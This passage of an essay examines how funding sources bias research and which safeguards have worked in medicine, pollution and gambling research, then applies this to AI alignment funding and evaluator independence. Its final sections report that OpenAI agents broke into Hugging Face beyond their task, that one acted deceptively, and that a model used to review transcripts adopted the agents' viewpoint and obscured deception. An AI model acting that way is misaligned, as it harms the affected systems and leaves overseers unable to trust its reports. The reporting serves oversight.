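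Strauss and colleagues used an AI model for part of their coding. If researchers used a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, it would be classifying papers about its own developer's products, so they would at least have to check its answers against those of human coders.

The study would also need enough papers. Suppose that half of the papers with disinterested funders reach reassuring conclusions. If developer funding had the same effect as the 1.27 ratio in drug research, 63.5 percent of developer-funded papers would do so. With p₁ and p₂ as the two shares, the standard formula is:

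papers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The calculation, 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.232) / 0.0182, gives about 207 papers in each group.

This assumes every paper is independent, but papers by the same team tend to agree. If each team writes m papers on average, and their conclusions have a correlation of r, the number should be multiplied by about 1 + (m − 1) × r. With four papers per team and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6.

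| Reassuring papers, disinterested funders | Reassuring papers, developer-funded | Papers needed per group if independent | Papers needed per group if teams write four each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 | 2,496 |
| 50% | 63.5% | 207 | 332 |
| 50% | 67% | 128 | 204 |
| 50% | 75% | 55 | 88 |

Undisclosed funding would further increase the number of papers needed. If disclosure were as poor as in the social media research, where 49 percent of articles had ties and 20 percent disclosed them, about 36 percent of the papers without visible ties would actually have them. The apparent gap would shrink from 13.5 points to 8.6, and researchers would need about 507 independent papers per group.

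Pairing papers on the same model and behaviour would make the rise to 63.5 percent easier to detect. If the papers in such pairs agreed 70 percent of the time, about 127 pairs would be enough, before any adjustment for shared authors.

Even that many may not exist yet. Strauss and colleagues found only 383 company papers and 795 university papers on all aspects of safety and reliability published in just over five years. The field has grown since then, but probably few papers with different funders have tested the same behaviour in the same model.

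The alternative is to commission studies in which many teams test the same models for the same behaviours. A lottery could decide whether a developer, a worried philanthropy or a public agency funded and supervised each team. If the organisers published every result, selective publication couldn't distort the comparison. The lottery would show whether a funder changes what a given team finds. But it would stop funders from choosing their own researchers, so it couldn't detect industrial selection, which may be the more important problem in a field with so few funders.

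## Which safeguards have worked in other fields?

Preregistration has the best measured record of the safeguards tried in other fields, although the evidence can't show how much of the improvement it caused. Disclosing conflicts of interest is far more common, but it changed little in a large randomised trial and made advisers more biased in some laboratory experiments. Preventing funders from choosing the studies or controlling publication also seems likely to help. The case for this rests on reasoning and a few examples, because nobody seems to have measured how much bias it removes.

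### Preregistration in large heart trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government funder, supported all of them, and each cost more than $500,000 a year. Kaplan and Irvin chose expensive trials because researchers publish nearly all of them, so publication bias shouldn't affect the results much.

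| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Researchers had registered all the later trials with ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US registry, which meant declaring their main outcome in advance. Earlier researchers had more freedom to choose it after seeing the data. Seven of the 30 earlier articles didn't specify a main outcome.

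Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials could have reported a success, which isn't far from the earlier 57 percent. This is the best evidence in the paper that registration mattered, but it is indirect, because it doesn't show that the earlier researchers chose their outcomes this way.

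The registered and later trials are the same trials, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin point out that the later trials didn't use tougher comparisons, since about 60 percent of the trials in each group used a placebo. A loss of industry support doesn't explain the fall either, because 23 of the 25 later trials had some company funding or donated drugs. However, ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The NHLBI had also become directly involved in running nearly 80 percent of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't call registration the cause.

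Their list of trials shows that the outcomes measured also changed. Roughly half of the earlier trials judged a treatment by an indirect sign such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later ones. Lowering someone's blood pressure is easier than keeping them alive, but the success rate also fell among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, from seven of 14 to one of 21. The treatments changed too. Nine of the later trials tested hormones, vitamins, magnesium or fatty acids, and none succeeded. Of the other 16, two succeeded, which is still far below the earlier 57 percent.

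Very large trials often fail to show that a treatment works. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 such trials (28 percent) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Compared with that rate, the NHLBI's early success rate looks high and its later one looks low.

Registration probably caused some, but not all, of the fall. The study covered publicly funded trials, and Kaplan and Irvin warn that its conclusions may not apply to trials sponsored by industry. For company trials, Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was roughly zero among preregistered psychiatric trials.

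### Accepting a study before its results exist

Registered reports go further than preregistration. Researchers send a journal their question and methods before they have any results. Reviewers can ask for changes, and the journal then commits to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Researchers therefore have much less reason to hunt for a welcome result.

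*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary articles and 44 percent of the registered reports.

A rate of 96 percent is hard to believe even without the comparison. Let h be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let power be the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. With the usual 5 percent rate of false alarms:

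share of positive results = h × power + (1 − h) × 0.05

If power is 80 percent, a common target, the share of positive results can't exceed 80 percent even when every hypothesis is true. To reach 96 percent honestly, psychologists would need to detect almost every real effect and be right about nearly every hypothesis they test. A share of 44 percent is much more plausible. With the same power and a 5 percent false-positive rate, it would mean about half of the hypotheses were true ((0.44 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.52).

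Registered reports may not explain the whole difference of 52 points. Researchers choose the format themselves, and they may choose it for ideas they doubt, including attempts to repeat someone else's surprising finding. Such ideas would fail more often in any format. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias and fewer false alarms are a plausible part of the explanation. Two years later, O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, still called the evidence that the format works as intended relatively limited.

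The comparison also wasn't about sponsors. But registered reports could help with poor study design, which preregistration alone doesn't address, because reviewers see the design while it can still be changed. If a drug company planned to test its product against a poorly chosen dose of a rival's drug, a reviewer could object before any patient enrolled. With ordinary preregistration, the company could register that plan and carry it out exactly as written.

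A journal that commits to publishing a result still can't make a company submit one. A sponsor could run a small private study first and submit a plan only if it expected a favorable result, or not use the format for products it was worried about.

### Registered trials that never report

Registration creates a public list of studies, which is very useful for finding out what is missing. It doesn't by itself make anyone publish.

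US law requires many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing. In 2020 DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. About 41 percent had posted results on time, and 64 percent had posted them at all. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the regulator hadn't fined anyone by then.

Companies did better than universities and other non-government sponsors at meeting the deadline for reporting results, which may seem surprising given the history of antidepressant trials. Large companies have staff whose job is to comply with regulations, while a university researcher may have moved on to another project. So missing results aren't always being hidden, but they can still cause publication bias.

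Another weakness is that researchers can change the plan after registering it. In the German trials described earlier, investigators often altered the main outcome in the registry, and the articles almost never mentioned the change. The registry keeps the old versions, so outsiders can find the change, but only if they check. Even if nobody checks, the registry may discourage the most blatant switching, because researchers know they could be caught.

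### Disclosure of conflicts of interest

Disclosing a conflict of interest takes little effort, and it lets readers trust the work a bit less. This works only if readers adjust their trust by roughly the right amount and the people with the conflict don't behave worse because they have declared it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both conditions in the laboratory. Volunteers guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars up close gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Some of the volunteers whose advisers earned more for high guesses learned how their adviser was paid.

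| How the adviser was paid | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| For high guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the volunteers more sceptical. They guessed $6 below the advice when they knew about the conflict and $3 below when they didn't. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the volunteers who knew about the conflict still guessed higher than those who didn't.

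Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. Some may have expected volunteers to discount the advice and exaggerated further to compensate. Others may have felt that volunteers who had been fairly warned were responsible for how they used the advice. The same researchers revisited these explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), which reports further experiments on when and why disclosure backfires.

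These advisers were strangers in a laboratory with no reputation to lose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these are unrealistic because they make it too obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying. The objection is reasonable, since a biased doctor or scientist is usually sincere and hard to spot. But Cain helped run the original experiments, so he has some allegiance to the idea that disclosure backfires, and the coin jars in those experiments are unrealistic too. The effect of disclosure probably depends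 a lot on the setting.

Unlike an adviser, a scientist normally declares a conflict when the work is finished, too late for the declaration to change the data. It could still affect how boldly the scientist writes the conclusion, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The best evidence from real research concerns the readers. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, in which 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts between 2014 and 2018. Some reviewers saw the authors' declarations of conflicts, and the others didn't. The reviewers then scored each paper's quality as usual, with an overall mark from 1 to 5.

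The average mark was 2.74 when reviewers saw the declarations and 2.70 when they didn't. For papers whose authors had conflicts, the averages were 2.96 with the declarations and 2.85 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both were in the opposite direction from what we would expect if disclosure made reviewers tougher. Seven more specific ratings didn't differ significantly either.

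The reviewers thought that conflicts in general were important and that they could correct for them, but they didn't do so for the paper they were reviewing. When John and colleagues asked them to imagine being in the other group and score the paper again, the imagined scores were almost the same as the real ones (2.67 against 2.69).

UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) attributes the lack of effect to a lack of clear guidelines on what reviewers should do with a declaration. If that is right, a journal might get better results by giving reviewers a specific task, such as checking the registry whenever a company paid for the trial. The reviewers may also have been right not to change their marks. They were judging quality, which isn't quite the same as deciding how far to believe the conclusion, and a company trial can be well designed.

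Disclosure also lets researchers sort studies by funder, a use that these experiments don't measure. Without disclosure, most of the evidence on sponsorship bias wouldn't exist. It may mainly help people who study hundreds of papers and do little for someone reading one.

### Independent access to the data

Readers usually have to take a study's data on trust. An outside team with the original records can check for errors, repeat the calculations and test whether different choices in the analysis would have changed the result. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a research organisation in the United States, did this with two contentious studies of air pollution.

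In 1977 the Clean Air Act began requiring vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, recalls that relations between the industry and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were poor, and that the result was "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the chief executives of the car companies agreed to set up a joint institute, the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which opened in 1980. As of 2000, the EPA typically provided half of HEI's money and 28 makers of vehicles and engines provided the other half.

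This is a pooled fund, meaning one that mixes money from several payers and lets a separate body choose the grants. Greenbaum, who was then HEI's president, describes the rules that keep the payers at a distance:

- The EPA and the main industry sponsors have to agree on the members of the board. The board then appoints HEI's scientific committees without asking them.
- A research committee chooses all the studies through open competition. The sponsors can suggest priorities for HEI's five-year plans, but they have no role in selecting or overseeing a study.
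- A different committee reviews the finished work, so the people who picked a study don't also judge it.
- Researchers have to report every analysis they performed, and HEI publishes all results, welcome or not, along with the review committee's commentary. They can also publish in journals.
- HEI takes no position on policy. Its board worries that an institute which had backed a rule would seem to be defending it in later studies.

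These rules stop sponsors from picking a friendly scientist or burying a bad result, and they stop researchers from quietly dropping an awkward outcome. The independent commentary makes it harder to overstate weak results. Sponsors still have some influence over which questions HEI asks.

In the Six Cities study, Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults in six US cities for 14 to 16 years. They reported in 1993 that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A study using American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults found a difference of 17 percent. When the EPA relied on both studies for new limits on fine particles in 1997, industry and members of Congress attacked the methods. Some critics demanded the data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

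Harvard and the ACS asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis. HEI's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Interested parties could suggest questions early on. A separate panel reviewed the final work, and the original researchers published their own comments alongside it.

The team first audited a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) reports a few coding errors, none of which mattered much. The recalculated risk ratio between the most and least polluted cities was 1.28 in the Six Cities data, compared with the original 1.26, and 1.18 in the American Cancer Society data, compared with the original 1.17.

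The team then analysed the same data in many other ways. Most didn't materially change the findings, but some did. In the Six Cities data, the link between particles and deaths became much weaker when the team allowed for the general fall in pollution over the years, although it remained statistically significant. In the ACS data, the link weakened when the team added sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, to the model or allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities. The reviewers also warned that no single study of this kind can prove that pollution causes deaths.

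The reanalysis supported the original studies but also showed where they were less certain than they had seemed. The carmakers had helped fund an organisation that then strengthened the case for regulating them. We shouldn't make too much of that, because the result suited the EPA, the other main funder, and any result would have pleased one side. But each side also had a strong reason to complain if the process looked unfair to it, which is an advantage of having funders who want opposite answers.

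We can't tell from one successful reanalysis how much HEI's approach reduces bias, if at all. Measuring that would require comparing HEI's studies with studies of the same pollutants that companies or the EPA funded directly. A reanalysis also can't repair a badly designed study, and it is slow. This one ran from 1998 to 2000, after the EPA had already set the new limits.

The balance between funders can also shift, because a government can lose interest in research just as a company can. According to the Health Effects Institute's (HEI) *Annual Report 2024* (2024), the EPA gave $6.0 million to HEI's air pollution programme in the year to June 2023, and industry gave $5.3 million. According to HEI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the EPA's grants for the programme had fallen to $2.2 million two years later, while industry's contribution had barely changed. The EPA also paid $5.1 million for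 energy research that year, so it still provided more than half of HEI's income, but HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received.

Some journals have tried a simpler form of independent checking. *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, won't publish an industry-sponsored study if only the company's statisticians analysed the data, according to *The BMJ*. After *JAMA* introduced this rule in 2005, it published fewer industry-funded trials, perhaps because some companies sent their papers to journals without such a rule. The rule would work better if every major journal adopted it at once, as many did with trial registration.

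### Levies and the single-payer problem

HEI's sponsors could stop paying if they disliked its work. A levy removes that option because the law requires every company in an industry to contribute. A public body then decides how to spend the money.

Since the early 2000s, Italy has made drug companies pay a levy of 5 percent of what they spend on promoting their products to doctors. Part of the money funds independent research through the Italian Medicines Agency, which invites proposals on questions that companies have little reason to study, such as treatments for rare diseases and direct comparisons between existing drugs.

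One of the trials the levy supported, ShortHER, tested whether nine weeks of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab would work as well as the usual year. A company would be unlikely to fund a study that could cut its sales so sharply, but the levy made it possible. The manufacturer could accept the main result, because the trial couldn't establish that nine weeks was good enough, although the shorter treatment caused fewer heart problems.

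The levy still leaves a funder with a stake in the results. The Italian Medicines Agency also negotiates drug prices, so, like other public payers, it has an interest in finding that cheaper treatments work. The levy also doesn't change the trials that companies continue to run themselves.

Britain introduced a levy on gambling companies in April 2025. Until then, companies had donated to research, education and treatment, mostly through a charity, and could decide how much to give. They now pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of their revenue after paying out winnings, with the highest rate for online gambling. The government expected to raise around £100 million a year and set aside 20 percent for research. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, distributes that money.

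A gambling operator that dislikes a study can no longer punish the researchers by giving less. This is a clear improvement in principle, but it is too early to know whether it has changed any findings. Researchers may still depend on operators for data about how people gamble. The government also collects taxes on gambling, so it has a modest financial interest in the industry.

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World began in 2017 with a promise of about $80 million a year for 12 years from Philip Morris International, which makes Marlboro outside the United States. It was a separate nonprofit with its own board, and its rules barred the company from controlling its research. The World Health Organization still urged governments not to work with the foundation.

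Formal independence didn't solve two problems. The first was that the foundation's mission was to end smoking, partly by moving smokers to less harmful products, and Philip Morris International was investing heavily in such products. The company didn't need to interfere with any grants, because a foundation that sincerely pursued this mission would pay for a lot of research on the company's preferred solution. The research may have been useful, since the products could help some smokers, but a tobacco company would have chosen the same kind of agenda.

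The other problem was that all the money came from one company. A foundation's staff don't need instructions to realise what could happen if they upset their only donor. The company later reduced its commitment, and in 2023 the two ended their relationship with a final payment. The foundation then changed its name and stopped taking tobacco money.

This suggests comparing such arrangements by how much of the budget a displeased payer could take away. At the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, one payer could have taken away essentially all of it. Industry provided about 40 percent of HEI's income in the year to June 2025. If the 19 vehicle and engine makers it lists as sponsors had paid all of that in equal shares, any one of them could have withdrawn only about 2 percent of HEI's income. Under a levy, a company can't lawfully withdraw anything, although a government could abolish the levy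 or cut the research budget.

A levy is better than HEI by this measure, and HEI is much better than a foundation with one donor. But the measure covers only pressure and doesn't capture whether the people choosing the grants have strong beliefs of their own.

### Refusing industry money

The most direct safeguard is to refuse the money. *The BMJ* reports that Cochrane won't let a company fund a review if the company has an interest in the findings. The journals *PLoS Medicine* and *The BMJ* refuse to publish research funded by tobacco companies, but don't apply the same ban to other industries.

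Refusing company money removes the funder's direct influence over the studies that remain. Some indirect influence may persist, since researchers without company money can still adopt methods that industry has made popular. Refusal also means fewer studies, and in some fields there would be hardly any. Companies were involved in most of the published trials in Oostrom's psychiatric data. Even among the publicly funded heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin list, nearly all of the later ones received company money or free drugs.

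Nobody knows exactly how much research a ban on industry funding would prevent. Governments and charities might pay for some of the lost trials, and some of the others probably weren't worth running. Tobacco is an easy case because researchers can study smoking without the industry's help. Drug companies' trials of new drugs would be much harder to do without, because those drugs exist only because the companies developed them.

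An invented example shows when the lost studies would be worth having. Suppose each trial's estimate of a drug's benefit is off by about 4 points through chance. With ten independent trials, the error in their average is about 4 / √10, or 1.3 points. Now add 90 company trials, each of which also exaggerates the benefit by b points. The average of all 100 has less random error, 4 / √100 = 0.4 points, but it is now too high by 0.9b. The typical total error is:

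√(0.4² + (0.9b)²)

If the bias in the company trials is 1 point, the total error is about 1.0, which is smaller than the error from the ten independent trials alone. If the bias is 2 points, the total error is 1.8, which is larger. The errors are equal when the bias is about 1.3 points. Refusing the money is therefore sensible when the bias is large compared with the uncertainty that would remain without the company trials, and harmful when the bias is small.

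Registering company trials and giving independent researchers access to the data can reduce bias, and this is often better than accepting every company study or rejecting them all. Rules against taking company money make most sense for work that combines or judges other people's studies, such as Cochrane's reviews. That work is relatively cheap, so independent funders can afford it, and reviewers have more room than trial researchers to steer the conclusion.

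### Comparing the safeguards

The safeguards act on different steps of research, so a field can use several together. Few of the studies in the table compared sponsored research with independent research, so most of the evidence is about whether a safeguard changes findings or behaviour in general.

| Safeguard | Step it acts on | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Choice of outcome and analysis | Positive heart trials fell from 57% to 8% (Kaplan and Irvin); other changes may explain part of this | A bad design passes if the researchers follow it; outcomes change without mention |
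| Registered reports | Design, analysis and publication | Positive results in 44% of papers, against 96% of ordinary ones (Scheel and colleagues); researchers chose the format | Sponsors can keep doubtful products out of it |
| Duty to report results | Publication | Shows which trials are missing; no measured effect on bias here | About 36% of due US trials had posted nothing |
| Disclosure | Readers' judgement | No significant change in reviewers' marks (John and colleagues) | Advisers exaggerated more after disclosing (Cain and colleagues) |
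| Reanalysis by an outside team | Data and analysis | The Six Cities result held up, with new caveats; one case | Slow, and can't repair a poor design |
| Pooled fund with opposed payers | Choice of researchers, and publication | Plausible; no measured effect on bias | Payers help to set priorities and can leave |
| Compulsory levy | Payer's power over grants | Plausible; Britain's is too new to judge | The public body may have its own interest in the answer |
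| Independent foundation with one payer | Day-to-day control of grants | Weak case on paper | The mission can suit the payer, who can stop paying |
| Refusing industry money | Choice of funder | Removes direct influence; effect on findings not measured | Could eliminate most trials in some fields |

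## Which of these safeguards does alignment research have?

Alignment research has many rules about whose money to accept, and at least one sizeable pooled fund in which a government body runs the selection. It has far fewer of the safeguards that worked best in medicine. None of the arrangements described below requires anyone to register a safety test in advance or publish its result, and outsiders can mostly see a developer's models and records only when the developer invites them. Nearly all the rules are voluntary, and much of the evidence that organisations follow them comes from the organisations themselves.

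### Whose money evaluators accept

METR seems to have tightened its donation rule over time. In an undated fundraising post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from employees of AI developers, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that it was usually stricter in practice. According to its website, METR now accepts no donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction.

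The rule bars even a $50 donation from an Anthropic engineer, but it doesn't cover shareholders. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for recommending grants to it, and SFF's original donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round. An early investor in Anthropic can therefore help pay METR's salaries. METR also takes money from pooled funds, which could pass on employees' donations unless they have a similar rule. Astralis, one of METR's supporters, has such a rule. According to Manifund, it refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy.

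METR does accept free computing from developers, and Barnes listed this among its conflicting incentives. A developer that disliked its findings couldn't cut METR's budget, but it could stop providing models to test. Refusing company money also makes hiring harder. Barnes wrote that METR competes with developers for staff, and that fundraising limits how many people it can hire.

Epoch AI does paid work for AI developers and relies on disclosure as its safeguard. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in disclosed amounts. For contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, the page lists only names, dates and subjects, so outsiders can't tell how much of Epoch AI's income comes from the companies whose models it tests. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and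 AI stocks, so it has a small financial stake in the industry.

Before accepting a project, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence and whether the work will be public. It presents these as questions to weigh, and it sometimes keeps work private, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that developers should pay evaluators a fair market price, as in more established industries. Apollo, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, won't accept fees that depend on an evaluation's outcome, or grants and investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Rules about donations don't address staff members' financial interests.

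These are sensible rules, but they can't stop a developer from hiring someone else next time. Even if Apollo Research's fee for an evaluation doesn't depend on the result, its chance of getting the next contract does. METR has less to lose from an unwelcome report, although it could still lose access.

Transformer found in March 2026 that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from developers' employees. The three groups may well refuse such gifts in practice, but readers can't tell.

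Anthropic requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but this rule may not cover donations from its shareholders, so a lot depends on the reviewer's own policy on such donations. If Anthropic commissions the review, it also chooses among the eligible reviewers. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure without accountability mechanisms that cover the whole industry.

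### Rules that funders set for themselves

Coefficient sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. On 22 October 2026 it announced that, by default, the shares would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, rather than to Coefficient or Good Ventures, the foundation of its main donors. Manifund reports that Coefficient said the policy was meant to keep its work on AI policy independent of any financial interest in the companies affected.

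The recipient, the Against Malaria Foundation, also describes the arrangement, which is some outside evidence that Coefficient follows this rule. It reports that a grant in August 2026 was its largest ever from Coefficient, and that Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

The policy removes the financial stake more completely than the moral one. Coefficient cares about malaria, and TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that about half of Coefficient's $2 billion budget for 2026 goes to global health charities. If the donated shares rise in value, a cause that Coefficient already supports will have more money. That still gives a funder that wants to do as much good as possible some incentive, though a much weaker one than owning the shares would. The policy also doesn't change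 Coefficient's beliefs about AI or its share of the field's funding.

SFF tries to limit the influence of its donors' beliefs by asking several people to recommend grants. In its main 2026 round, these recommenders worked on three tracks called Main, Freedom and Fairness. SFF had expected the Freedom track to receive $2–4 million, but it received $31.2 million, which suggests that the recommenders had real influence.

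But the recommenders didn't make the final decisions. Some applications that the evaluators had recommended didn't go ahead, and Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises SFF's rounds, said in September that the process had caused confusion and a backlash from some evaluators. The company says it doesn't want to work with people who advocate violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. The first standard is easy to defend, but the second is vague enough to exclude harsh critics of AI companies or of the funders.

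SFF now also consults nine outside organisations on disputed grants, but they have no veto. It has named four, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI. These groups know the field well, but they also work in it and could be judging rivals. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has a stricter separation, since its sponsors can suggest priorities but have no part in choosing studies.

### The Alignment Project

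The closest counterpart to HEI is the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's pooled fund. Its backers include AI companies and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. The institute, which is part of a government department, runs the selection, and experts review the proposals. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a contribution of $7.5 million. According to OpenAI, the money doesn't influence the selection process and only pays for more of the projects that have already passed review. If so, the timing is a useful protection, because a company can't easily steer a round after the proposals have been reviewed. But it doesn't protect later rounds, because applicants will know who the backers are and may avoid topics they think would annoy them.

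OpenAI's word that it has no influence is also not very strong evidence. The institute could provide better evidence by publishing how it ranked the proposals before OpenAI's money arrived. Outsiders could then check whether the extra grants went to the next projects on the list.

The Alignment Project's funders balance each other less than HEI's did. HEI's funders wanted opposite answers, whereas nearly all of the Alignment Project's corporate backers would gain if people believed alignment was solved. Some of its philanthropic backers may lean the other way, but the British government's interest is mixed.

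Companies can also withdraw their money from the Alignment Project. OpenAI's contribution is £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million, or about a fifth, while the average industry sponsor of HEI provides only about 2 percent of its income. A single company that disliked the findings could therefore do much more damage to the Alignment Project by leaving. Under a levy like Britain's on gambling companies, OpenAI would have to keep paying whatever the research found. But a levy requires legislation, and lawmakers would have to decide which companies count as frontier developers, whereas the Alignment Project could start as soon as enough backers agreed to pay.

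### How independent was the Hugging Face investigation?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outsiders investigated how the agents had behaved. Two worked for METR, and the third, Redwood Research's chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt, was contracting with METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

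| | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $400,000 of free computing credits | Any payment from OpenAI |
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits | Control over the length and number of visits |
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, for analysing the records | The main model involved in the attack |
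| People | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Nothing they reported |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions | OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned fixes |
| Publication | The terms in outline, and their findings | Anything non-public that OpenAI chose to redact |

Since OpenAI paid no fee, donors to METR and Redwood presumably covered the salaries. Redwood's largest supporter is Coefficient, which in September 2026 announced another grant to Redwood of more than $70 million over two years, according to Manifund. So neither group needed OpenAI's money to survive. TNW points out that if AI shares become the main source of such donations, a fall in their price would shrink the budget for checking AI companies, perhaps just when the checking mattered most.

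The free credits also affected the analysis of the transcripts. No one could read so many long transcripts in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but weren't confident they would have caught them. Another developer's model might have been more independent, but using one would have required OpenAI to let the transcripts leave its control.

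OpenAI also decided how long the investigators stayed and which records they saw. It first planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators said that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit it added a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

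This is a good check because it didn't rely on OpenAI's assurance that nothing was missing. But METR writes that the return visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly. OpenAI was entitled to stop after two days, and if it had, the public would have had a less accurate account.

METR would have liked a broader scope. Six of the seven questions resembled ones it had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. The question is fair, but its answer could shift some blame away from the model. The scope left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Those questions would matter most to someone deciding whether alignment was solved.

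OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an outline of the terms. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others, and readers can't check the paraphrases. METR does state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR could therefore have warned readers about a damaging cut, even if it couldn't have told them what was missing.

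OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, METR says it worried that a report like this could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It says the worry affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive claims. So although METR had refused payment, its hope of future access still put it under pressure, which would be more likely to soften the report's wording than to change its facts.

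The findings weren't flattering to OpenAI. About 700 agents joined the attack, and many recognised that it was outside their task. This is decent evidence that the terms didn't produce a whitewash, although Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

Some readers still objected to the terms. One commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive conditions and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have full editorial independence and the same kind of access as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The commenter suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents if developers won't offer it.

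AI companies now give METR much better access than they did at first, though still only by invitation. *Clarifying METR’s auditing role* explains that METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it had found. More recently, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence about how they control AI agents. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed.

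### Preregistered safety tests

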